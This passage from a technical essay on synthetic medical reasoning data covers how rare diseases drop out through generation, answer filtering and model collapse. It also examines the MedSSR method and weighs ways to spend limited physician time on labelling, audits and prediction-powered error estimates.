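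Someone still has to notice when a protocol doesn't apply, as with the patient whose creatinine doubled in six days. A second strategy helps with this even if it rarely supplies the final answer. Two physicians who reach the same diagnosis by different routes also provide better evidence than one physician who repeats the same argument, and the same should hold for a model's attempts. A student model that has kept only pattern recognition can mistake an aortic dissection for a heart attack in each of 64 attempts.

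The experiments on coverage described here used puzzles and mathematics, so they are weak evidence about clinical or legal reasoning. The audit of medical distillation by Jiang, Peng and colleagues offers some indirect evidence against narrowing. A majority vote of 64 answers beat a single answer by 1.8 points before distillation and by 8.1 points afterwards. Voting adds almost nothing when a model gives the same answer every time, so the student's answers seem to have become more varied. One possible reason is that the student had already been through reasoning training, which may have narrowed its strategies before the audit began.

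However, more varied answers don't necessarily come from more varied strategies. The audit sorted steps by role and did not label each trace's strategy. A direct test would be to sample several traces per patient before and after distillation, then have physicians label the strategy of each trace without knowing which set it came from.

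## What happens to rare cases?

A rare case is an uncommon situation, such as a disease that most physicians never see, a common disease that looks unusual, or an exception to a legal rule. A dataset can lose rare cases while keeping rare ways of reasoning, or the reverse. Traces that diagnose heart attacks by pattern, by elimination and in other ways don't teach a student model about aortic dissection. A dataset can also cover a thousand diseases but use the same six reasoning steps for all of them.

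### Where rare cases drop out

Rare cases can disappear when a model writes the questions, when a filter checks the answers, and when a test averages the scores.

A condition that makes up one in 1,000 real cases has a 0.37 chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being absent from 1,000 random samples. If the generator produces it half as often, that chance rises to 0.61. Generators are likely to underproduce rare cases. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that common ways of choosing a model's next words favour probable sequences, so even a perfect model of the data would write too much typical text. A low temperature has a similar effect. Where one word decides between a common and a rare disease, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so a disease with a probability of 10% appears 1.2% of the time.

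Answer filtering then removes the questions that the teacher gets wrong, which will often be those about conditions it knows least. If rare cases are 5% of the questions and pass the filter 30% of the time, against 90% for the rest, their share of the surviving data is:

0.05 × 0.30 / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 1.7%

If the generator had already halved their share to 2.5%, the result would be 0.8%. Giving the teacher four tries, as Mu and colleagues did, would raise the 1.7% to 3.8% if the tries are independent.

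An average test score barely registers the loss. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Medical Reasoning with Knowledge-enhanced Data Synthesis*, used a test of 1,200 questions from MedMCQA, of which 45 concern rare diseases. A student that gets 15 more of those wrong loses 1.25 points, and 15 more right answers on the other 1,155 questions would hide it. (This is a different team from the one behind *NaturalThoughts*.)

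A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss many urgent cases. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a model that sorts emergency patients' complaints with 96.4% accuracy but catches only 59.4% of the urgent ones. A much simpler model catches 87.3% of them, although its overall accuracy is 81.0%.

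### Model collapse

When models are repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models, the loss of rare cases can compound. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. A model first loses the tails of the distribution, the improbable events, and later its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The researchers attribute the collapse to three sources of error: finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

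Finite sampling alone can eliminate rare cases. Suppose each round draws 1,000 cases at the frequencies found in the previous round, with no other error. A disease that doesn't appear in one round will have a frequency of zero in every later round.

| Rounds | Chance of losing a disease that starts with 1 case | Chance of losing one that starts with 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.1% |
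| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. The rarest words can therefore disappear in the first round of recursive training, while common ones last a long time.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and then on its own output. Later generations of the model produced more of the text to which the original assigned high probability, but accumulated errors also led them to produce some text that the original never would have. An unusual statement from a late generation may therefore be the result of these errors rather than a rare fact.

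### Four rounds of clinical notes

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained successive generations of models on medical data. Each generation started from the same base model and trained only on the previous generation's output. In one set of clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real text to 464 after one generation and 222 after four. In radiology reports, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample by the fourth generation, while pneumonia and other common findings remained.

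The fall in the number of different terms after one round is probably overstated, because the first synthetic set was smaller than the set of real notes and would contain fewer different terms anyway. Based on the published word counts, the real notes contained about 447,000 words and the first synthetic set about 260,000. The later sets were slightly larger than the first, so size can't explain the further drop from 464 to 222.

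In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on eye-clinic notes went from using 11,195 different words to 37,456, but its use of terms for types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%. Much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant, and counting different words would not have revealed the decline in glaucoma terms.

The results for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) contradict each other. The abstract lists it among findings that disappear, and one test shows the detection rate falling from 82% to 30%. Elsewhere, the last model reports pneumothorax in 95% of X-rays and also classifies 95% as normal. The overall decline is clear, but the figures for single diseases deserve caution.

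### If the real data stay in

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that such experiments discard the old data in every round, whereas in practice data accumulate. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the previous set, the error on test stories rose from round to round. When they added the synthetic stories to all earlier stories, including the originals, the error stayed level or fell.

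They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten times as much as one. With accumulation, round *i* adds at most 1/*i*² as much as the first, so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error, however many rounds there are. If the growing set contains only synthetic data, the error grows more slowly than with replacement but still without limit.

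These results concern average error, which rare cases hardly affect. In an experiment with photographs of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer had glasses or accessories. A disease seen in one patient in 1,000 is more likely to disappear, as the glasses did.

Later work has mostly narrowed the dispute to how realistic the assumptions are. Seddik, Chen and colleagues, in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), find that collapse is unavoidable with synthetic data alone but can be avoided if the synthetic share stays below a limit they estimate. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulation still produces a worse model than real data alone. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the critics' view that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions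 and may be lower in realistic training. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) calls the loss of variety inevitable when synthetic data fully replace real data. It also repeats an argument that under-represented groups, such as speakers of less common languages, may be affected earlier and more severely.

The amount of real data needed depends on the case. Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original text. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 25% real radiology reports ended up using 43 different words, fewer than the 62 used by models trained with no real reports. Filtering the synthetic reports for quality raised the count to 93, still far below the 3,611 at the start.

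### How much of this applies to distillation?

Errors can't compound in a single round of distillation, so it isn't model collapse. If a model generates both the questions and the traces, and the student fine-tunes on nothing else, the process resembles the first round of replacement, and the 37% in the table's first row applies. But the student's earlier training on human text remains, as in accumulation, so it may still retain information about a disease that is absent from the new data.

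If the questions come from real exams, as in Sun and colleagues' pipeline, the generator can't lose cases, but the filter still can. MedS3 has similar protection because its self-training returns to the same exam questions in each round. The MedPsy pipeline has more stages where a rare disease could drop out, because models generated the questions as well as the traces, and one of the question-writing models had been trained on a teacher model's traces.

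Li and colleagues offer some evidence that synthetic questions written from real ones can preserve rare cases. They had GPT-4.1 write each new question from two real ones, and 13% of the new questions concerned rare diseases, without any special effort to include them. They count 5,889 rare-disease questions in existing training sets, which is 14% of the 42,729 questions that require reasoning. (A caption in the paper gives 3%, but that is the share of all 194,496 questions.) If the real questions came from the reasoning set, the share of rare-disease questions barely fell. However, the overall share doesn't show how many different rare diseases the new questions still cover.

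### Raising the share on purpose

Li and colleagues' method, MedSSR, lets a developer choose the share of rare diseases:

1. A program picks two real questions and draws a random number.
2. If the number is below a threshold, the program picks one of 12,445 rare diseases at random and retrieves four passages about it from medical articles, textbooks and similar sources.
3. GPT-4.1 writes a new multiple-choice question from the two real ones and any retrieved passages.
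4. The model in training answers the question eight times, and its most common answer becomes the label.
5. The model goes through reinforcement learning on 43,000 of these questions, then on 43,000 real ones with answer keys.

GPT-4.1 supplies only the questions, so the student learns from its own traces. The labels from step 4 stay fixed during training. When the researchers recomputed the vote as training went on, the model collapsed to identical answers, as Rahman and colleagues' model had.

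The results below compare MedSSR with earlier medical models built on Llama, and with reinforcement learning on the 43,000 real questions alone:

| Model | Rare diseases | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 68.6% | 57.4% |
| UltraMedical | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| MedReason | 70.0% | 60.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, distilled from GPT-4o | 70.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama, real questions only | 71.5% | 61.1% |
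| Llama, MedSSR | 75.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen, before training | 62.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen, real questions only | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen, MedSSR | 73.4% | 67.0% |

The earlier models gained less on rare diseases than on the general tests. HuatuoGPT-o1, for example, gained 2.3 points on rare diseases and 4.9 on the general tests. The 3-point ceiling on rare diseases that Li and colleagues describe holds only for Llama, since Qwen gained 5.0 points from real questions alone.

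Llama also started with a higher score on the rare-disease questions, which left less room to improve. Training on real questions removed about 9% of its errors in both columns. HuatuoGPT-o1 removed 7% of the errors on rare diseases and 12% on the general tests, so distillation seems to have neglected rare diseases more than reinforcement learning did. (The columns overlap, because about 11% of the questions in the general tests also count towards the rare-disease score.)

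MedSSR's advantage on rare diseases is substantial, but retrieval explains less than half of it. The researchers varied the share of rare diseases in Qwen's synthetic questions:

| Share of rare diseases | Rare diseases | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.8% | 63.6% |
| 13% (no retrieval) | 71.1% | 67.2% |
| 25% | 73.4% | 67.0% |
| 33% | 74.4% | 66.4% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 66.1% |

The increase from 13% to 25% raised scores on rare diseases by 2.3 points and lowered scores on the general tests by 0.2. The other 3.6 points of the gain over real questions alone came from synthetic questions without retrieval. Removing the rare diseases altogether also lowered general test scores by 3.6 points, so training on rare cases may help with other cases. The remaining questions may also have been easier.

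The comparison favours MedSSR in two ways. Li and colleagues chose the 25% share by looking at test scores, and they trained MedSSR on twice as much data as the model trained only on real questions. When they doubled the real data to match, Qwen scored 64.2% on the general tests, still below MedSSR's 67.0%. They don't report this check for rare diseases.

### Can a vote label what the model barely knows?

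Physicians judged four of 500 synthetic questions and answers from MedSSR to be wrong, three of them harmfully. If a quarter of the sample concerned rare diseases, at most four of about 125 rare-disease items were wrong. Majority voting should still be least reliable on the questions that MedSSR adds, because the model has read little about the diseases they cover.

That error rate is hard to reconcile with the 62.5% that Qwen, the model that voted on the labels, scored on the rare-disease test before training. Voting can't plausibly raise this to 99%, so either the synthetic questions are much easier than the real ones or the physicians approved some answers too readily. There is slight evidence that the physicians were too lenient. One senior and one junior physician judged each of the first 200 questions, and the one error a senior physician found was in a question the junior physician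 passed.

Training on voted answers can reward false reasoning even when the vote is correct. One synthetic question describes a child with Worster-Drought syndrome, a rare condition in which poorly developed nerve pathways impair the mouth and tongue. The model chose the right answer in five of eight attempts, but the published winning trace equates the syndrome with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a different disorder that affects breathing. A losing trace makes the same mistake but reaches a different diagnosis. Reinforcement learning would reward the winning trace, including its false claim.

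GPT-4.1 had a correct description of the syndrome when it wrote the question, but the model that voted on the label did not. A judge given the same passage, as in Yun and colleagues' pipeline, could have caught the error. Adding this check would take little extra work, since the program has already retrieved the text.

Checking for disagreement among the votes catches only some errors. The clearest published failure concerns carpal tunnel syndrome, a common condition, where all eight attempts chose the same wrong answer. The model had learned that wasting of the thumb muscles counts against the diagnosis, when it is a sign of an advanced case. A filter for split votes would have flagged Worster-Drought syndrome for review but missed the carpal tunnel error.

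Li and colleagues argue that later training on real questions can correct such mistakes. This is plausible for carpal tunnel syndrome, which appears in many exams, but much less so for rare diseases. There are 5,889 real questions for 12,445 diseases, which is fewer than one question for every two diseases.

### What oversampling can and can't add

Apartsin and Aperstein survey synthetic clinical communication, such as patient messages and ambulance reports, and give control over rare cases as a main reason to generate data. A developer can deliberately sample dangerous cases instead of waiting for them to occur.

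Most of the studies in the survey test models on more synthetic text, but one used real questions that patients had asked about their medicines. Few of those questions signal a serious risk. Two reviewers labelled 5,000 of them, and GPT-4.1 wrote additional critical ones for the training set. This raised GPT-4.1's own score as a classifier from 0.78 to 0.85 on macro-F1, a measure that gives critical and ordinary questions equal weight. The improvement is good evidence that adding synthetic examples of rare, urgent messages helps a model recognise them, but it doesn't show that a model can write sound reasoning about them.

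The survey also warns that rare cases are the hardest to portray faithfully. The generator has seen the fewest examples of them, so it tends to produce stereotypes or omit details. Asking for 500 cases of aortic dissection might produce 500 men with tearing pain and a widened chest X-ray, but no case like the man in the chest-pain trace, whose X-ray was normal. Paraphrasing real cases doesn't solve this, because it can only vary what those cases already contain.

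Oversampling can also make a student overestimate the probability of rare diseases. Suppose rare diseases make up 3% of real cases and 25% of the training data. A student that learns the training mix starts with odds about 11 times too high, so a patient with a 5% chance of having a rare disease would get an estimate of 36%. That could lead to needless scans and biopsies. Exams are unlikely to reveal the problem, because rare diseases are also more common in exams than in clinics.

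### Starting from a list

Random generation is inefficient for covering rare cases that a model must not miss. A condition that occurs in 1 in 1,000 cases needs about 3,000 random samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and about 28,000 for a 95% chance of appearing at least 20 times. With 50 such conditions, 3,000 samples would include all of them only about 8% of the time. A developer who has a list of the conditions can instead request 20 cases of each.

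MedSSR draws diseases at random from a list of 12,445, giving each the same weight. If retrieval accounted only for the rise from 13% to 25%, it was used for about 6,000 questions, and about 60% of the diseases were never drawn. A list of disease names also misses unusual forms of common diseases, such as a heart attack without chest pain.

A specialist would choose differently. An emergency physician's list for chest pain would be short and start with the conditions that kill quickly and that treatment can stop. It would specify presentations as well as diagnoses, such as an aortic dissection with a normal chest X-ray, a dissection that mimics a heart attack on the ECG, or a clot in the lung in a young woman with no risk factors. Apartsin and Aperstein use the term "scenario-driven" for generating data from a defined set of patients and encounters like this, and note that the effort lies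 in building and validating the set.

In law, a statute already lists some of the rare cases. Bashir and colleagues generated questions section by section, so obscure provisions got the same treatment as well-known ones. But some exceptions exist only in court decisions, and a lawyer would have to add those.

An answer filter would remove many of the listed cases after they are generated, so a developer should count how many examples of each item pass the filter and send the rejected ones to a specialist instead of deleting them. Test scores should also be broken down by item. The list still contains only the cases its author thought of, and a sample of real records may include some that nobody would have thought to list.

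## Where should the few specialist hours go?

An emergency physician could spend an afternoon listing chest-pain emergencies, correcting a couple of hundred step labels, or estimating how much of a finished dataset is wrong. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a guide for ecologists with a similar shortage of experts, calls all the expert effort available to a project its "expert budget" and notes that every stage draws on it.

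### What an hour buys

Papers on these pipelines rarely report how long the specialists worked, so the table below relies on guesses: one minute to judge a step (the optimistic rate used earlier for PRM800K), three minutes to settle a dispute, and ten minutes to write a short case or skim a guideline.

| Task | One hour produces | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Defining steps and error types | Part of a labelling guide | Every label that follows the guide |
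| Writing seed cases | 6 cases | Every question generated from them |
| Choosing sources | Decisions on 6 guidelines | Every trace written from them |
| Correcting labels | 60 labels | Those steps, and any model trained on them |
| Settling disagreements | 20 rulings | Those steps, and similar disputes if the guide records the ruling |
| Auditing | 60 checked steps | The estimated error rate of the whole dataset |

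Early decisions affect the most data. One reading of the kidney-dose template, for example, covers 150,000 problems. Bad early decisions also waste the most labelling time. Lightman and colleagues first had labellers judge several alternatives for each step, and let them write their own when all were bad. Labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. The researchers then switched to complete solutions and ended each task at the first error. The first phase supplied only about 5% of the final labels. Two physicians could find such flaws in a few hours by trying out a draft guide on 100 steps.

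Specialists could also help select the source text. Abonizio and colleagues lost 38% of their guideline text by cutting every document at a fixed length. A physician could have spent a few hours marking which sections of the longest documents to keep.

Correcting labels takes more work than you would expect from the final count. Lightman and colleagues collected about 1,086,000 labels but kept about 800,000, because they discarded unfinished tasks and labels used for quality control. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had three experts check each of about 40,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Solutions in their test set averaged about seven steps. At that length and one minute a step, three full readings of every solution would take 14,000 hours.

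Having three experts label each step makes most sense for a test set. If each expert independently mislabels 10% of steps, the majority label is wrong on 2.8%. For training data, the same hours would produce single labels for three times as many steps, which may be worth the extra errors.

### Choosing steps by uncertainty or disagreement

In active learning, a model helps choose which examples people label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists several kinds of selection rule, including uncertainty sampling, which picks examples the model is unsure about, and query-by-committee, which picks examples that several models disagree on.

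Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, combined the two ideas in a method called ActPRM. Their PRM has many output layers, or heads, on top of one language model. Each head starts from different random weights and gives its own probability that a step is correct. For each step, a program computes the mean of these probabilities, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the heads disagree. It selects a trace for labelling if either of these conditions holds at any step up to the first predicted error:

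max(μ, 1 − μ) < 0.95, or σ > 0.005

Here are three ways the heads might score the false step 3 of the chest-pain trace:

| Heads' scores for step 3 | μ | σ | Does step 3 trigger labelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unsure | 0.80 | 0.004 | Yes, because μ is too far from 0 or 1 |
| Mostly confident, but different | 0.97 | 0.020 | Yes, because σ is too high |
| All confident | 0.99 | 0.001 | No |

Wu and colleagues use a simpler rule, which needs only repeated checks by one model. Each check either names the first faulty step or reports no error. The score is:

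consistency = checks that give the most common verdict / all checks

Suppose eight checks of the chest-pain trace produce three verdicts of no error, three of an error at step 3 and two of an error at step 4. The consistency is 3/8, or 0.375. In the project's second round, traces below 0.5 were candidates for expert labelling, so this one would have qualified. The same formula works when the verdicts come from different models or from several people.

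Labelling methods can also disagree. In *Dyve* (2025), a model judge checked the error positions that rollouts had found. Filtering for agreement and rebalancing the labels reduced about 1.2 million noisy rollouts to 117,000 examples. Discarding disputed examples is reasonable in mathematics, where new examples are easy to generate, but in medicine a specialist's label may be most valuable on the disputed ones. If rollouts marked step 3 of the chest-pain trace correct and a judge marked it wrong, that conflict would be a good reason to show the step to a physician.

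### How many labels does selection save?

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues made an early estimate of how much it helps to choose which solutions receive step labels. They used a small process reward model (PRM) to score 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions they selected for training, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. Their largest PRM supplied the labels in place of human annotators. Selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. Retraining the small PRM between rounds made the process unstable and did not improve results.

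Duan and colleagues tested ActPRM on 100,000 mathematics traces. With half the labels, it scored an F1 of 67.3 on ProcessBench, matching a PRM trained on all of them and beating random selection at the same budget by 3.3%. They then used it to select traces from a pool of more than a million. The resulting PRM scored 75.0, 1.5 points above the PRM trained on rollouts and a large judge, at about 6% of that PRM's estimated labelling cost. They chose their thresholds using the same benchmark, but most of the other settings they tried also beat random selection.

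In both studies a model wrote the labels, so the savings were measured in labels, not people's time. The steps selected for labeling are the uncertain ones, which are probably harder than average. If a physician needs two minutes for a selected step and one for a random step, halving the number of labels saves no time.

Wu and colleagues did use human experts. Their verifier is a model that looks for the first error in a shortened version of a trace. Its F1 for detecting whether a solution contains an error, without a reference answer, was 75.5 before training, 75.4 after the first stage, 79.0 after the second and 83.1 after the last. The amount of data grew between stages, and the last stage added reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence that the whole process works, but they can't show how much the selection rule contributed, because they don't compare selecting uncertain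 examples with selecting random ones.

A study of case notes suggests that the best rule for choosing what to label depends on what the labels are for. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) estimates how well a policy for making decisions about clients would work. A selection rule designed for that estimate needed 25% to 31% fewer expert labels than random selection for the same precision. Choosing notes by uncertainty alone achieved little of that reduction. Developers should therefore expect to label different steps when training a PRM than when estimating a dataset's error rate.

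### Labelling one example per cluster

Another way to stretch a specialist's time is to copy each label to similar examples. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, did this for a health-advice guardrail, a small model that detects health advice in another model's output. They produced the training data as follows:

1. A language model reads a text from an existing dataset, writes a question that the text could answer, and then answers the question to produce a new text.
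2. A classifier trained on the existing datasets sorts the new texts by predicted label.
3. Within each group, a program turns the texts into embeddings and gathers similar ones into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each text to the nearest of a chosen number of centres (20 by default).
4. A person labels the text at the centre of each cluster.
5. The program copies that label to every other text in the cluster.

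To check the copied labels, the researchers read two random texts from each cluster. They found 87.5%, 90% and 100% of those labels correct for texts made from three source datasets. The first two percentages imply about 40 texts, and so 20 clusters, per dataset. If the third dataset also had 20 clusters, 60 human labels covered 16,072 texts, or about 270 per label.

That is an impressive saving, but the check covered only 40 labels. With 35 correct, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. Taking two texts from every cluster also gives too little weight to the large clusters, where a wrong label does the most damage.

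The task suits clustering because the label depends largely on a text's topic. Cheng and colleagues' guardrail detects health advice without trying to separate helpful advice from harmful. Even so, most of the mistakes they found were health-related texts labeled "advice" that contained no explicit advice.

Step labels are harder to copy because a few words can make a step false. "A normal chest X-ray makes dissection less likely" and "a normal chest X-ray rules out dissection" would probably have similar embeddings. Suppose a cluster holds 160 steps like the first and 40 like the second. If the centre is a sound step, the program copies its "correct" label to all 40 false ones. Checking two random steps would miss the problem 64% of the time (0.8²), and checking ten would miss it 11% of the time.

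Rare cases are especially easy to miss. When Cheng and colleagues tested their guardrail on 5,000 real texts, only eight contained health advice. Unsafe steps that rare, scattered among large clusters of safe ones, would almost never be at the centre of a cluster. Clusters are still useful for sending cardiology steps to cardiologists, or for showing a specialist the range of a dataset. Before copying a label across a cluster, a developer should have a specialist check several of its members, and should split the cluster if their labels differ.

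### Errors that every model makes with confidence

Selection by uncertainty has a more basic weakness, because it works only if the model is uncertain about the questions it gets wrong. It would skip the carpal tunnel question that Li and colleagues' model got wrong in all eight attempts. Adding other models helps only partly, because models often make the same mistakes.

A hypothetical dataset has 100,000 step labels from a model judge. Of these, 5,000 are low-confidence labels, and 30% of those are wrong. The other 95,000 are high-confidence labels, and 2% of those are wrong.

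| | Unsure | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Wrong labels | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Wrong labels found by checking 1,000 unsure steps | 300 | 0 |
| Wrong labels found by checking 1,000 random steps | 15 | 19 |

Checking unsure steps finds almost nine times as many wrong labels as a random check, so it is the better way to collect corrections. But it finds none of the wrong labels that were assigned confidently, which make up more than half of all wrong labels. The random check finds 19 of these. If a physician notices that six of the 19 treat a normal test result as ruling out a disease, the developer can search the whole dataset for similar steps. A random check is therefore worth some of the specialist's time even though it finds few errors.

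Wu and colleagues built in some protection against this by spending 80% of each round's labels on uncertain solutions and 20% on random solutions about which the verifier was confident. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, the 20% consisted of high-scoring solutions rather than random ones.

When Wu and colleagues used their finished verifier to inspect a public dataset, however, they had experts check only traces that it flagged. The verifier flagged 53,700 of 674,000 mathematics traces. The experts read 50 of those and agreed with the verifier on 44, so the researchers estimate that more than 7.0% of the dataset contains errors. This figure is a minimum because nobody sampled the other 620,300 traces. If 2% of those contain an error, the estimate rises by 1.8 percentage points.

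Steps chosen for their uncertainty contain more errors than the rest, so their labels can't be used as an audit without correction. In the example above, an uncorrected audit would estimate that 30% of labels are wrong, when the true figure is 3.4%. Weighting each label by one divided by its chance of selection corrects for this. But a low-uncertainty step with a 1% chance of selection then counts as 100 steps, so a single mistake can change the estimate a lot. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor uncertainty scores make such estimates very noisy. To reduce the noise, it mixes in random selection, using more of it when the scores are less reliable.

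### How large should a random audit be?

In a random audit, every step in the finished dataset has the same chance of selection. If a specialist checks n steps and finds that a share p of them are erroneous, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a sample of 1,000 steps and a measured error rate of 10%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 / 1,000), or about 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 8.1% and 11.9%. Checking the sample at one minute per step takes about 17 hours. Halving the margin would take four times as long. A sample of 1,000 steps gives nearly the same margin for a dataset of 100,000 steps as for one of ten million.

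The formula works only under certain conditions:

- **The steps are independent.** Five steps from the same trace often stand or fall together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, checking 200 whole traces of five steps gives a margin of 2.8 points instead of 1.9. Taking one step from each of 1,000 traces avoids this, but the physician then has to read up on 1,000 patients.
- **The specialist judges each step without help.** *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) treats the quality of human labels as dependent on effort, because annotators may rely on AI assistance. An auditor who can see the judge's label may simply accept it.
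- **The developer fixes the sample size in advance.** Checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they look good makes the usual margin too narrow. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method for developers who want to stop early.

An audit of the whole dataset also reveals little about rare cases. If 1% of steps concern aortic dissection, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. A developer who needs an error rate for dissection has to sample those steps separately.

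### Combining the audit with a model's labels

An audit ignores the labels that a model judge has already given to the other 99,000 steps. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the dilemma: a small set of human labels gives an imprecise estimate, while a large set of model labels gives a biased one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. With 1 for an erroneous step and 0 for a correct one, their estimate of the error rate is:

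estimate = model's average over the unaudited steps + mean of (specialist's label − model's label) over the audited steps

Suppose a judge marks 12% of 100,000 steps as erroneous. A physician then audits another 1,000 steps from the same source, of which the judge marked 130 as erroneous. She finds 80 errors that the judge missed and clears 30 steps that it wrongly marked, which brings the total to 180. The mean correction is (80 − 30) / 1,000, or 5 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 12% + 5%, or 17%.

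The audit alone would have given 18%. But the judge faulted 13% of the audited steps and only 12% of the others, which suggests that the audit happened to draw a slightly worse sample. The combined estimate allows for this. Its margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the corrections / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

Here n is the number of audited steps and N the number of unaudited ones. The margin is 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for the audit alone. The audit alone would need about 1,360 steps to match that margin, so using the judge's labels saves around six hours.

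The saving depends on the judge. Suppose it had missed 130 errors and wrongly faulted 80 steps. The correction would still be 5 points, but the margin would grow to 2.8, worse than ignoring the judge altogether. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = specialist's rate in the audit + λ × (model's rate in the unaudited steps − model's rate in the audit)

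With λ at 1, this is the original estimate (18% − 1%), and with λ at 0 it uses the audit alone. The method sets λ from the data. For the poor judge, λ would be about 0.23, which reduces the margin to 2.3 points.

The judge must not have trained on the audited steps, since it would look more accurate on them than on other steps. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that prediction-powered inference is valid only if the predictions are independent of the audited data. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions also need a sampling plan that doesn't change in response to earlier labels. A developer who learns from a precise estimate that 17% of the steps are erroneous still doesn't know which unaudited steps to fix.

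### Dividing 100 hours

Suppose a hospital research group has 100 hours of physicians' time and plans a dataset of 100,000 synthetic steps about chest pain. Using the same guesses about speed, it could divide the time like this:

| Hours | Task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Write a labelling guide and have two physicians test it on the same 150 steps | Lightman and colleagues' change of design; otherwise judgement |
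| 15 | Write 60 seed cases and review 30 source documents | Mostly judgement |
| 17 | Audit 1,000 random steps | Sampling theory |
| 8 | Have a second physician relabel 300 of the audited steps and settle the differences | Physicians' known disagreements; the number is judgement |
| 40 | Correct 2,400 labels: 1,920 uncertain or disputed, 480 random and confident | Experiments in mathematics |
| 10 | Audit 600 new random steps after the corrections | Sampling theory |

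The two audits have the firmest basis, because their margins of error follow from the sample sizes in any field. Chance would not easily explain a fall in the error rate from 17% in the first audit to 12% in the second, but it could easily explain a fall of less than about 3.5 points.

The case for spending most of the 40 hours on uncertain steps is weaker. If the savings in mathematics carried over, 2,400 selected labels would be as useful as 4,800 to 6,200 random ones, but those savings came from models labelling for models. The 80:20 split comes from Wu and colleagues, who didn't show that it beats other ratios. Including some steps the judge is confident about is easier to defend, because labelling only uncertain steps would miss the mistakes it makes with confidence.

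The argument for the first 25 hours is mainly that early decisions affect every later step. Li and colleagues found that a larger share of rare diseases raised scores on rare diseases, which gives some support for the seed cases, but their cases came from a list and a model, not from physicians. None of these studies shows that 25 hours is better than 10 or 40.

The group should also be ready to change the plan after the first audit. If the error rate is 3%, it could move some of the 40 hours to rare and dangerous cases. If the rate is 30%, correcting 2,400 labels by hand would fix only a small share of the 30,000 erroneous steps, so the physicians' time would be better spent on improving the sources, the guide and the judge's prompt. If a step takes three minutes to check instead of one, the first audit would use half the budget. Cutting the audit to 400 steps would bring it back to 20 hours,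 with a margin of error of 2.9 points at a 10% error rate.

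## How close do synthetic labels come to specialist judgement?

In an audit, a label counts as wrong whenever the specialist disagrees with it, even though a second specialist might have agreed with it. This limits how often an accurate model can agree with any one specialist. If two physicians each label 90% of steps correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of steps (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An equally accurate model whose mistakes were also independent would agree with each of them 82% of the time, and a model that never made a mistake would agree with each of them 90% of the time.

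### How often physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, measured this disagreement in HealthBench, the set of health conversations that Vitabile and colleagues used as a test. Physicians, usually two per case, decided whether a model's reply met a given criterion. Across 60,896 of these decisions, the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked about 77% of criteria as met, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is a little under 0.4.

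HealthBench reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians roughly as well as physicians agreed with each other. That is near the upper limit for a model, but a model at that limit could still differ from a given physician on more than a fifth of cases.

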